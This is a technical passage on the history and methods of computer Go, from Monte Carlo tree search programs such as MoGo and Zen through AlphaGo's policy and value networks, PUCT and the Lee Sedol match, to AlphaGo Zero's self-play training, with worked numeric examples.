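Games against professionals used handicaps, in which Black places several stones before White's first move. One stone makes up for about one amateur rank, and nine is the largest handicap in regular use. As late as 2000, programs had not won with nine stones in their yearly games against strong young players. Couëtoux and colleagues list these later wins, among others:

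| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chun-Hsun Chou, 9 dan | 7 stones |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 stones |

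The list contains only wins, some from series that the program otherwise lost, so it shows the best results rather than typical ones. Still, the handicap fell from nine stones to four in less than four years, then stayed at four through 2013.

On the 9×9 board, programs could compete with professionals without a handicap. MoGo beat the 5-dan professional Guo Juan in a fast game in 2007, and Fuego beat Chou in 2009. The best humans could still beat them, though, and Zen lost six straight games to three professionals in November 2012.

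By 2015 the strength of Go programs on 19×19 had changed little. Silver and colleagues, who used these programs as opponents for AlphaGo, listed both Crazy Stone and Zen at 6 dan on KGS and the open-source program Pachi at 2 dan. They gave no KGS rank for Fuego, but in their own tournament it rated about 150 Elo below Pachi and nearly 800 below Crazy Stone.

### Why progress slowed

Go programs gained less and less from faster computers. On 19×19, MoGo with 2,000 simulations per move won 90.5% of its games against MoGo with 1,000, a gain of about 390 Elo. With 512,000 simulations, it won 58.5% against MoGo with 256,000, a gain of about 60 Elo. More simulations often did not correct the mistakes that programs still made.

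In a capturing race, for example, two groups surround each other, and the first player to fill all the empty points next to the other's group captures it. Eight such points can be filled in 40,320 orders, many of them equivalent. A human can tell who wins by counting the points, but the program spends its search time comparing equivalent orders, and its playouts usually contain too little Go knowledge to settle the race. Several separate fights cause similar trouble, because a search of the whole board mixes their moves together and doesn't follow any fight to its end.

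The ko rule forbids retaking a stone immediately if that would repeat the position, so a player first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer. Good players save such threats for ko fights, but MCTS programs tended to waste them. The programs valued a move by averaging results over the opponent's replies, so a threat with only one good answer looked too strong while the average still included the other replies. The harm from wasting a threat may appear only much later, beyond the search tree, where the playouts were full of mistakes.

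Gelly and Silver had already found in 2007 that the obvious remedy, a stronger playout policy, could fail. They built a playout policy from RLGO's evaluation function. With little randomness added, it won more than 90% of its games against MoGo's playout rules when both played without search. They then used each policy inside UCT on 9×9, with 5,000 simulations per move, against GNU Go at its lowest level. The learned policy won 9.4% of the games, hardly more than random playouts (8.9%), while MoGo's rules won 48.6%. The learned policy was also much slower, but that cannot explain the result, because the number of simulations was the same.

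Playouts need to produce an accurate average result, and a stronger playout policy does not necessarily do that. In an even position, two weak players who make equally serious mistakes will still each win about half the games. A stronger policy may make fewer mistakes, but if most of them hurt Black, the average will wrongly favour White.

A method called simulation balancing therefore adjusts the playout policy until its average results match the values from a much deeper search. It minimises

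the sum over training positions s of (V(s) − V\*(s))²,

where V is the average playout result and V\* here is the value from the deep search. Individual playouts may be wrong as long as their errors cancel. The program Erica tuned 2,000 playout parameters for 9×9 in this way, and it won the 19×19 Olympiad in 2010. But other programmers reported that the method sometimes weakened their programs, and leading programs such as Zen relied increasingly on handwritten Go knowledge. In 2013 Couëtoux and colleagues still considered the encoding of human expertise the main bottleneck.

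### Other games

MCTS needs only the rules of a game, so it suited general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. MCTS programs came to dominate competitions in this field. They also became the strongest programs at Amazons, Hex and Havannah.

Lines of Action was a harder test because alpha-beta programs already played it better than any human. Players try to connect all their own pieces on an 8×8 board, and games can end suddenly through tactics, much as in chess. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Lines of Action*, Winands, Björnsson and Saito show a position in which MCTS chose a losing move after five seconds because that move had won 67% of its simulations. Alpha-beta took less than a second to find the correct move, which forced a win in seven moves, counting both players' moves, but had won only 48% of its simulations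 in MCTS.

Winands and colleagues therefore let the tree store proven results. A position is a proven win if at least one move leads to a proven loss for the opponent, and a proven loss if every move leads to a proven win for the opponent. These results replace the playout averages, so one refutation is enough to reject a move. Their program also had a good evaluation function, which Go programs lacked. The program used it to check each playout every three moves, and stopped the playout as soon as one side had a decisive advantage. With these additions and playouts based on expert games, the program beat the best alpha-beta program.

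## AlphaGo: neural networks inside the search, 2015 to 2016

Earlier Go programs used handwritten rules or simple pattern models to identify good moves. AlphaGo, built by Google's London company DeepMind, kept the tree search but used deep neural networks for its move probabilities and much of its evaluation. Given a position, a policy network outputs a probability for every legal move, and a value network outputs the expected result as a single number.

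Silver and colleagues trained four parts, one of which only helped to train another:

| Part | Purpose | Training data | Time per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | Priors in the tree | 28.4 million positions from human games | 3 ms per position |
| Playout policy | Moves in playouts | 8 million positions from human games | 2 µs per move |
| Self-play policy network | Training games for the value network | 1.28 million games against earlier versions | Not used in play |
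| Value network | Scores for leaves | 30 million positions from separate games | Similar to the policy network |

### Learning moves from human games

The supervised policy network receives the board as a 19×19 image with 48 values for each point. These give the colour of the stone there, its age in moves, the number of empty points next to its group and similar facts that follow from the rules. Two of the values show whether a move would win or escape a ladder, so the network did not have to learn to read ladders. Ladders were behind many of Crazy Stone's losses in 2006. The network has 13 layers. A unit in the first layer covers a 5×5 window of the board, and each of the next 11 layers widens the view by one point in every direction.

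The training positions came from games by 6 to 9 dan players on KGS. Each training step changes the network's weights σ in the direction that raises the probability of the move a that the human chose in position s:

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂σ.

The best version, trained for three weeks on 50 GPUs (graphics processors), predicted 57.0% of the human moves in a million positions held back for testing. The previous record was 44.4%.

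The version that played matches was slightly less accurate. The 57.0% came from a network with 256 filters, or pattern detectors, in each layer, which averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The match version had 192 filters and looked at one orientation at a time. Silver and colleagues compared the two, and one in between, by their winning rates against the match version:

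| Filters | Orientations | Moves predicted | Time per position | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 (match version) | 1 | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 | 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

A network that was half a percentage point more accurate won two games in three when played without search. The most accurate network still lost almost every game when used inside the search, because it took more than ten times as long per position.

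The policy network takes 3 ms to choose a move, which is too slow for playouts, because a playout of 300 moves would take 0.9 seconds. The playout policy chooses 300 moves in 0.6 ms, but it predicts only 24.2% of human moves. It adds up learned weights for about 110,000 small features, most of them local patterns around the candidate move or the opponent's last move. AlphaGo also stores the most likely moves from its search tree and usually repeats them in playouts when the same local patterns appear.

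### Improving the policy by self-play

A network that imitates human players also imitates their mistakes. Silver and colleagues therefore copied the supervised network and trained the copy to win. It played whole games against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training changed its weights ρ for every move it had made:

Δρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a|s) / ∂ρ,

where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A win makes all of the network's moves in that game more likely, and a loss makes them all less likely. This punishes good moves in lost games too, but over many games the moves that contribute to wins gain probability on balance.

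The training took one day on 50 GPUs and used 10,000 batches of 128 games. The program drew opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions of the network, because a network that plays only its latest version can learn tricks that work against no other opponent. The program added the current version to the pool after every 500 batches.

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the supervised one. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi. Self-play accounts for only part of this improvement, since AlphaGo's supervised network alone won 55% of its games in a separate tournament against Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move.

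### Why the value network needed 30 million games

The value network learns to predict the result of a game played from a given position, with the self-play network playing both sides. Its target is the value under one strong policy, used in place of the unknown value under perfect play.

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete human games, and it overfitted. A game of 200 moves yields 200 positions, each differing from the last by one stone, and all with the same result. The network could lower its training error by memorising the results of individual games, which did not help it evaluate positions from new ones. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on the test games.

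They solved this by taking only one position from each game, in 30 million new games. The program generated each example as follows:

1. Pick a random number U from 1 to 450.
2. Let the supervised network play the first U − 1 moves.
3. Play one legal move at random.
4. Let the self-play network finish the game for both sides.
5. Store the position after the random move, together with the result.

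The first three steps make the positions varied. Because the self-play network chooses every move after the stored position, the game's outcome is an unbiased sample of the value that the value network has to learn. Storing every position would have given hundreds of times more data from the same games, but most of the positions would have been nearly identical.

After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the network's error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. The gap between training and test error had fallen from 0.18 to 0.008, so the network was no longer memorising games. The test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 are not directly comparable, because the first is for human games and the second is for self-play.

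On positions from human games, a single output of the value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 playouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as 100 playouts by the self-play network and used 15,000 times less computation. Playouts of about 150 moves each would explain that ratio, since 100 of them would need 15,000 network evaluations.

### PUCT: a bonus scaled by the prior

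UCB1 has no information about a machine until the gambler plays it. Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*, added a predictor that gives each machine a weight M before the first play, with the weights summing to 1. If there have been t plays in total and s of them were on a given machine, its score is

average payout + √(3 ln t / (2s)) − (2/M) × √(ln t / t).

The last term is a penalty, which is large for machines with a low weight and shrinks as t grows. Rosin proved that the regret after n plays is at most (17/M\*) × √(n ln n), where M\* is the weight of the best machine. For UCB1 with K machines, the worst-case regret is of order √(K n ln n). Ignoring constants, the predictor improves the bound if it gives the best machine a weight above 1/√K. With 361 possible moves, this threshold is 1/19, or about 5%. Rosin's main example was computer Go, but he left open whether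 the rule would work in a full program.

AlphaGo uses a variant called PUCT, which selects the move m with the largest

Q(m) + c × P(m) × √N(node) / (1 + N(m)).

P(m) is the prior from the policy network, N(node) is the total number of visits to the moves at the node, and c is a constant. The prior now multiplies the bonus instead of setting a penalty, and there is no logarithm, so Rosin's bound does not apply to this formula.

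If a node has 100 visits and three possible moves, and c is 1.5, the bonus for each move m is 15 × P(m) / (1 + N(m)).

| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| Second | 0.3 | 25 | 0.15 | 0.173 | 0.323 |
| Third | 0.1 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The search selects the second move, which has the best average and a moderate bonus. If its average stays at 0.15, it gets 15 simulations in a row before the third move overtakes it. UCB1, with its bonus doubled to suit results between −1 and +1, would score the moves at 0.83, 1.36 and 2.71 and select the third. The choice again depends heavily on the constant. With c = 5, which AlphaGo used in the match against Fan Hui, the scores would be 0.52, 0.73 and 0.83, and the search would also select the third move.

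Unlike UCB1, PUCT does not have to try every move once, because its bonus for an untried move is finite. A move with a low prior may therefore go unvisited for a long time. As long as moves have equal averages, PUCT divides the simulations among them roughly in proportion to their priors. But it does not drop a move for good, because a move's bonus keeps growing while other moves are visited. If the node above went from 100 visits to 10,000 while the third move stayed at five, that move's bonus would grow tenfold, compared with a factor of 1.4 under UCB1.

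The supervised network gave better priors than the self-play network, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues presumed that this was because human players choose from a wide range of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates probability on a single best move. If the best move in a position is a network's second choice, a prior of 0.3 rather than 0.03 will initially give it about ten times as many simulations. The priors only have to include the good moves, since the search can then compare them. A leaf evaluation should instead reflect strong play, and a value network trained on the self-play network's games did better in AlphaGo than one trained on the supervised network's games.

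### From the leaf back to the root

The standard loop adds a node in every simulation, but AlphaGo adds a position only after the move leading to it has had more than about 40 visits, because each new node needs an evaluation by the policy network. On an empty board, its 40 search threads could run about 40,000 playouts per second, but the two GPUs reserved for the policy network could evaluate only about 400 positions per second, at 4.8 ms each. The program adjusts the threshold during the search so that it adds new nodes no faster than the GPUs can evaluate them.

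At the leaf, AlphaGo combines the value network's output v with the result z of one playout:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz.

With λ = 0.5, v = 0.4 and a lost playout, V is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.3. A won playout would have made it +0.7.

The search does not wait for the networks. Ordinary processors run the tree search and the playouts, and put positions in a queue for the GPUs. When a new node enters the tree, it gets temporary priors from a fast pattern model, and the policy network's priors replace them when they are ready. The playout result and the value network's output also arrive at different times, so each move has two sets of counts and totals. Its action value is

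Q = (1 − λ) × W_v/N_v + λ × W_r/N_r,

where v marks the value network and r the playouts (rollouts). The program evaluates each leaf position only once with the value network, but runs a new playout every time it reaches the leaf. Virtual losses keep the threads apart. AlphaGo does without RAVE, which brought no further gain once the policy network supplied priors.

AlphaGo plays the most visited move and, like Erica, searches longer if another move has the highest average value, Q. It resigns when the highest Q falls below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

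The single-machine version of AlphaGo used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. A distributed version kept the tree on one machine and sent playouts and network evaluations to others. It used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs in all.

### Tests against other programs

With five seconds per move, the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. It also gave Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi four handicap stones and won 77%, 86% and 99% of those games. (White kept the usual 7.5 points for moving second, so the handicap was a little smaller than normal.)

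AlphaGo's extra hardware does not explain its margin over its opponents. Running on one GPU instead of eight, with two seconds per move, it still rated 2,181 Elo, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone. Two GPUs raised the rating to 2,738, four to 2,850 and eight to 2,890. The distributed version reached 3,140 and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. Enlarging it to 280 GPUs added only 28 points.

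Silver and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing the parts one at a time. Without the policy network, the search took its priors only from the pattern model.

| Leaf evaluation | Elo with policy network | Elo without policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and playouts (λ = 0.5) | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Value network only (λ = 0) | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| Playouts only (λ = 1) | 2,416 | 1,457 |

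The supervised policy network had an Elo rating of 1,517 without any search. With playouts alone and no neural network, AlphaGo's search was weaker than Crazy Stone, so its advantage came from the networks rather than better search code. The policy network had the largest effect: removing it from the full program lowered the rating by 813 points, compared with 713 for the playouts and 474 for the value network.

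The value network alone was good enough to beat every earlier program, but the mixture won 99% of its games against the version with λ = 0 and 95% against the version with λ = 1. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two evaluations complement each other. The value network estimates the outcome of strong play, which would be far too slow to simulate. A playout uses weaker moves but reaches the end of the game, where the score is exact. When two estimates make different mistakes, their average can be better than either. The result applies to this value network, and DeepMind removed playouts altogether in 2017.

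The ratings are approximate. The version with playouts alone was rated 239 points above the version with the value network alone. That gap predicts a winning rate of 80%, but the version with playouts won 61% of the games between them.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. From 5 to 9 October 2015 he played five formal games against the distributed version, with an hour per player plus three 30-second overtime periods. AlphaGo won all five, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five informal games with only the overtime periods, and Fan Hui won two. He had chosen the time limits, and both sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

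During this match, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had in its match against Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue scored positions with a handmade evaluation function. AlphaGo's networks were much slower than that function, but they picked out the relevant moves and scored positions that no handmade function could score well.

Five games against one 2-dan professional were weak evidence of how AlphaGo would do against the best players. For the next match, DeepMind improved the networks and the search and challenged Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes the conditions and each game. Each player had two hours plus three 60-second overtime periods, there was no handicap, and the prize was a million dollars. AlphaGo won the first three games, on 9, 10 and 12 March 2016. Lee won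 the fourth on 13 March, and AlphaGo won the fifth on 15 March.

### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one) on the fifth line from the edge. Google reported after the match that, according to the program's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. Professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo win.

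If that probability was the policy network's prior, the search must have found the move in spite of it. With c = 5, as in the Fan Hui match, and an untried move's Q counted as 0, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit only after at least 40,000 simulations if the best alternative has a Q of 0.10. Its results then matter more and more, and if it keeps scoring better than the alternatives, it will collect most of the visits. A low prior thus delays a move without excluding it, so the search can play moves that the policy network, trained on human games, considers very unlikely.

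Later evidence supports move 37, although AlphaGo's win does not prove that it was the best choice. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, a newer Go program, whose preferred line was another exchange of moves followed by the same shoulder hit. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis also said that AlphaGo's evaluation put the program clearly ahead from the middle of the game, when professional commentators could not tell who was leading.

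In the fourth game, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half. Lee, playing White, then wedged a stone between Black's stones in the centre with move 78. Google put the probability of this move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, and Lee won after 180 moves.

In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion among Go players, Uberdude inferred that the wedge's low probability had kept it out of most of the simulations before Lee played it. This is consistent with how PUCT works. When other moves look equally good, a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets one simulation in 10,000. At that rate, it takes about 400,000 simulations through the position to reach the 40 visits that AlphaGo needed to add a node in the Fan Hui match. The search would have had almost nothing to reuse when Lee played the wedge.

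The low prior of Lee's wedge at move 78 explains why AlphaGo was unprepared for it, but not why AlphaGo then answered badly. Once Lee had played the wedge, every simulation started from the position after it, so its prior no longer mattered. Either the good continuations also had low priors, or the leaf evaluations were wrong, or both. UCT had similar trouble with search traps in chess.

Fan Hui later studied the program's data from the match. *Challenge Match* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), a commentary on the fifth game, describes an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that cost AlphaGo a group of stones and looked like another blunder. The data showed no confusion, unlike in game four, and AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. It had been 56% at move 26 and passed 70% by move 68, after the dead stones had helped AlphaGo gain territory elsewhere. Fan Hui still considered the exchange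 poor by human standards and thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to decide the game immediately.

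## AlphaGo Zero: learning from the search's own choices, 2017

The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used its networks to guide the search but did not train them on the search's results. For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, and repeated this several times. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to the whole program. AlphaGo Zero starts from random weights and uses no human games. It trains one network to predict both the moves its search chooses and the winner of the game.

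### Search as policy improvement

For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an expected result v between −1 and +1. The search uses p as its priors, runs 1,600 simulations and counts the visits to each move. Dividing the counts by their total gives a second set of probabilities, π. Choosing moves by π usually gives much stronger play than choosing them by p, because the search has examined what follows each move. The network then learns to output probabilities closer to π, so the next search starts from better priors and can improve on them.

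This is a form of policy iteration, a method from around 1960 that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the value of each position under the current policy, and policy improvement uses those values to choose better moves. In a problem small enough to store every value exactly, the policy never gets worse from one round to the next. Go has far too many positions for that, so the network stores an approximation and the guarantee no longer holds. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves the policy, and self-play games using this search evaluate the improved policy, since each result is a sample of how well it does from the positions in that game.

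The policy also gets much more specific feedback than in AlphaGo's self-play training, which rewarded or punished all the moves in a game together. In AlphaGo Zero, the network learns from a separate search result for each position, whoever wins the game.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explained why visit counts improve on the priors. AlphaGo Zero selects moves with PUCT, as AlphaGo did. Grill and colleagues showed that the resulting visit shares track the probabilities y that maximise

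the sum over all moves of Q(m) × y(m), minus λ × KL(p, y), with λ = c√N / (K + N).

Here N is the number of simulations, K the number of legal moves and c the constant in PUCT. KL(p, y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(m) × ln(p(m)/y(m)). It is zero when y equals p and grows as y moves away from p. The first term favours moves with good results, and the second keeps the policy close to the network's. Since y = p has no penalty, the best y must have an expected result, judged by Q, at least as high as p's.

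In this example, a position has three moves, and the program runs 1,600 simulations with c = 1.5.

| Move | Network's p | Average result Q | Visits | Search's π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.244 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.300 | 960 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.269 | 240 | 0.15 |

All three moves have a PUCT score of about 0.319. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that equal scores characterise the best y. These averages give an expected result of 0.266 under p and 0.281 under π, a small gain that the program makes at every move.

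The penalty weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search depends less on the network's priors. With the same averages and only 16 simulations, the best probabilities would be 0.47, 0.33 and 0.20, close to the network's priors. With 160,000 simulations, the second move's probability would be 0.94.

The argument takes the Q values as given. If the network misjudges positions in the tree, Q is wrong and the search can make the policy worse. Visit counts also approximate the best y poorly when there are few simulations per legal move, a weakness that later programs addressed.

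### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, posted in May 2017, five months before the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. In their algorithm, Expert Iteration, a tree search is the slow "expert" and a neural network is the fast "apprentice". The apprentice learns to imitate the expert's decisions, then guides the expert's next searches.

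"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" tested a similar method, called expert iteration, on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one experiment, a network trained on the full distribution of the search's visits was about 50 Elo stronger than one trained only on the move the search chose. If two moves received 48% and 45% of the visits, the distribution shows that they are almost equally good, while the single-move target records only the first. The final program, which also started without human games, beat MoHex, a former Computer Olympiad champion.

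Parts of the loop predated AlphaGo Zero. In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and colleagues trained a network to play Atari video games by copying the choices of a tree search. But their search never used the network, so the search could not improve and give the network better choices to copy.

### One training cycle

Three processes run at the same time during AlphaGo Zero's training. One plays games, one trains the network on them, and one tests the trained network.

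The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself in each round. Every move takes 1,600 simulations, or about 0.4 seconds. The program turns the visit counts into probabilities with the formula

π(m) = N(m)^(1/τ) / the sum of N^(1/τ) over all moves,

where τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visits, which gives 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 in the example. At τ = 0.5, they would be 0.14, 0.81 and 0.05, and as τ approaches zero, the most visited move gets everything. AlphaGo Zero uses τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each game and draws its move at random from π, so that the games start in many different ways. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

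In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the method as open-source software at Facebook. They found the original description ambiguous about whether the training targets after move 30 are the full visit distributions or just the chosen moves. ELF OpenGo trains on the full distributions throughout.

Random openings do not help with a good move that the network considers nearly impossible, because the search hardly visits such a move. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds noise to the priors at the root during self-play:

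P(m) = 0.75 × p(m) + 0.25 × η(m).

The values η(m) are random numbers that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03. This small parameter makes them very uneven. With 361 legal moves, on average about two moves each get more than a tenth of the total, and only about 19 get more than a hundredth.

Suppose a move has a network probability of 0.0001, Google's figure for both move 37 and move 78 in the Lee Sedol match. If its noise value η is 0.1, its prior rises to about 0.025. As long as its results are no worse than those of other moves, it then gets about 40 of the 1,600 simulations, when it would otherwise probably get none. Any particular move gets noise this high in only about one position in 170, but the program plays millions of games. The search can still reject the move if its results are bad.

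In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu (2019) described two problems with this noise. Most moves it promotes are bad, but their visits still count towards π, so the network learns to predict them. A good move may also look bad on its first visit and never get another. Wu's program KataGo therefore guarantees each visited root move a minimum number of simulations, the square root of 2 × P × N. For a prior P of 0.025 and N = 1,600 simulations, that is about nine. Before training, KataGo removes visits that PUCT would not have chosen without this guarantee, unless the move turned out to be good. Without these two changes, KataGo needed about 25% more training to reach the same strength.

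To save time, the program resigns games it rates as lost. It sets the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of the resigned games could have been won, and checks this by playing one game in ten to the end.

While self-play continues, the training process draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one, with 1,600 simulations per move and a temperature near zero. The new network takes over self-play only if it wins more than 55% of these games.

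A new network that is no better than the old one has about a 2% chance of passing this test. One that is about 35 Elo better, enough to win 55% in the long run, passes about half the time. The test therefore keeps bad networks from generating training data but also delays some good ones. AlphaZero dropped it. When Tian and colleagues trained small networks for 12 hours with AlphaGo Zero's process and with AlphaZero's, the network from AlphaZero's process won 100–0. They attributed this to AlphaZero's self-play machines being able to use each new network immediately. KataGo kept an easier test, which requires 100 wins in 200 games.

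### The loss on one position

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − the sum over all moves of π(m) × ln p(m) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The last term multiplies the sum of the squared weights by c = 0.0001, a different constant from the one in PUCT. This term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

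Take the three-move position again, and suppose that the network gave v = 0.2 and the player to move won. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The policy part is

−(0.25 × ln 0.50 + 0.60 × ln 0.30 + 0.15 × ln 0.20) = 0.173 + 0.722 + 0.241 ≈ 1.14.

The total loss is 1.78, plus the term for the weights. Even a perfect prediction, p = π, would leave a policy loss of 0.94, because π is spread over three moves. Training can therefore reduce the policy loss by only about 0.20.

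The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is p − π, which is +0.25, −0.30 and +0.05 here, so training lowers the first score, raises the second and slightly lowers the third. Subtracting these slopes from the scores once would change the probabilities from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.40, 0.41 and 0.19. Real training steps are much smaller and average the slopes over all 2,048 positions in the batch.

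The win also raises v towards +1, but losses from similar positions lower it. If the player to move wins 60% of such games, the average result is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so v = 0.2 is already the best prediction.

Training on every position of each game had made AlphaGo's value network overfit. AlphaGo Zero also trained on every position, but it had a constant supply of new games. If games averaged 200 moves, its first run generated about a billion positions and drew 1.4 billion training examples from them, so each position was used only once or twice on average.

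Sharing a network with the policy also helped value prediction. Silver and colleagues trained a combined network on complete human games and multiplied the value part of the loss by 0.01. Its squared error in predicting results was 0.177 on the training games and 0.185 on the test games. The test error was half that of AlphaGo's separate value network after similar training.

### What was left of Monte Carlo

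The new search is simpler than AlphaGo's:

| | AlphaGo, 2015 | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Input for each point | 48 values, including ladders | 17 values |
| Networks in the search | Separate policy and value networks | One network with two outputs |
| Evaluation of a leaf | Average of the value network and a playout | The network's v |
| New nodes | Added after about 40 visits | Added at the first visit |
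| While the network computes | The search continues | The search thread waits |

The 17 input values give the stones of each player in the current position and the seven before it, and the colour to move. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position. A single evaluation gives both the leaf's value and the priors for its moves, so AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaGo, has no reason to delay adding new nodes.

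The program still has the rules of Go, a network built for a square grid, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. It lacks the rule against filling its own eyes that earlier programs, starting with Gobble, needed to keep their playouts sensible. DeepMind tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run.

AlphaGo Zero uses no playouts, so the name "Monte Carlo" is mostly historical. The original method averaged the results of random games, whereas AlphaGo Zero averages the outputs of a network, and PUCT also involves no chance. The textbook *Learning to Play* similarly describes evaluation in MCTS as sampling and evaluation in self-play programs as generalisation by a network.

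The search is still slightly random because the program rotates or reflects each position at random before the network evaluates it, and because parallel threads can finish in a different order from one search to the next. The root noise and the random choice of opening moves are used only in training. The most important random samples are now the results of whole self-play games, which the network learns to predict. AlphaGo Zero still estimates values by playing games to the end, but it does so during training, running a full search before every move.

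### Three days and forty days

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks easier to train. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, even though that version had taken several months to train.

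After 72 hours, the two programs played 100 games under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero won all 100, which implies a true winning rate of at least 97%, with 95% confidence. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48 TPUs on many machines.

Training needed far more hardware than the match. At 200 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, one machine would take about 12 years to play 4.9 million games. Finishing in three days would require about 1,500 searches running at once. DeepMind did not report how many machines it used for self-play, which Tian and colleagues suspected took the most computation. Their reimplementation, ELF OpenGo, used 2,000 GPUs, and an early version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. Wu's KataGo later surpassed ELF OpenGo's final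 network with about a fiftieth of the computation, partly because Wu added Go-specific inputs and training targets.

DeepMind's second training run used a network with 40 residual blocks and lasted about 40 days, with 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the resulting program had a rating of 5,185 Elo, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version and 3,144 for the Fan Hui version. The strongest opponent, at 4,858, was AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. Master used AlphaGo Zero's learning method and type of network, but its training started from human games and it kept AlphaGo's handmade input features and playouts.

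AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11 with two hours per player, close to the 87% win rate their ratings predict. Human knowledge was therefore not necessary to reach this level. The match does not show that this knowledge was harmful, because Master differed from AlphaGo Zero in its starting point, its inputs and its use of playouts at once.

### Human games and network design

To compare self-play with human data more directly, Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same 20-block design on human games from KGS. They tested both networks on professional games that were in neither network's training data.

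| Network | Professional moves predicted | Squared error on results |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-play network was better at predicting the winner. When both networks were used with search, the human-trained program was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours of training. Matching human moves is therefore a poor measure of strength at this level.

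The comparison also reflects differences other than who played the games. Self-play kept producing new games from stronger players, while the collection of human games was fixed. In each position, the human-trained network had only the chosen move as a target, while the self-play network had a distribution over all the moves. In Hex, training on the distribution instead of the chosen move had added about 50 Elo.

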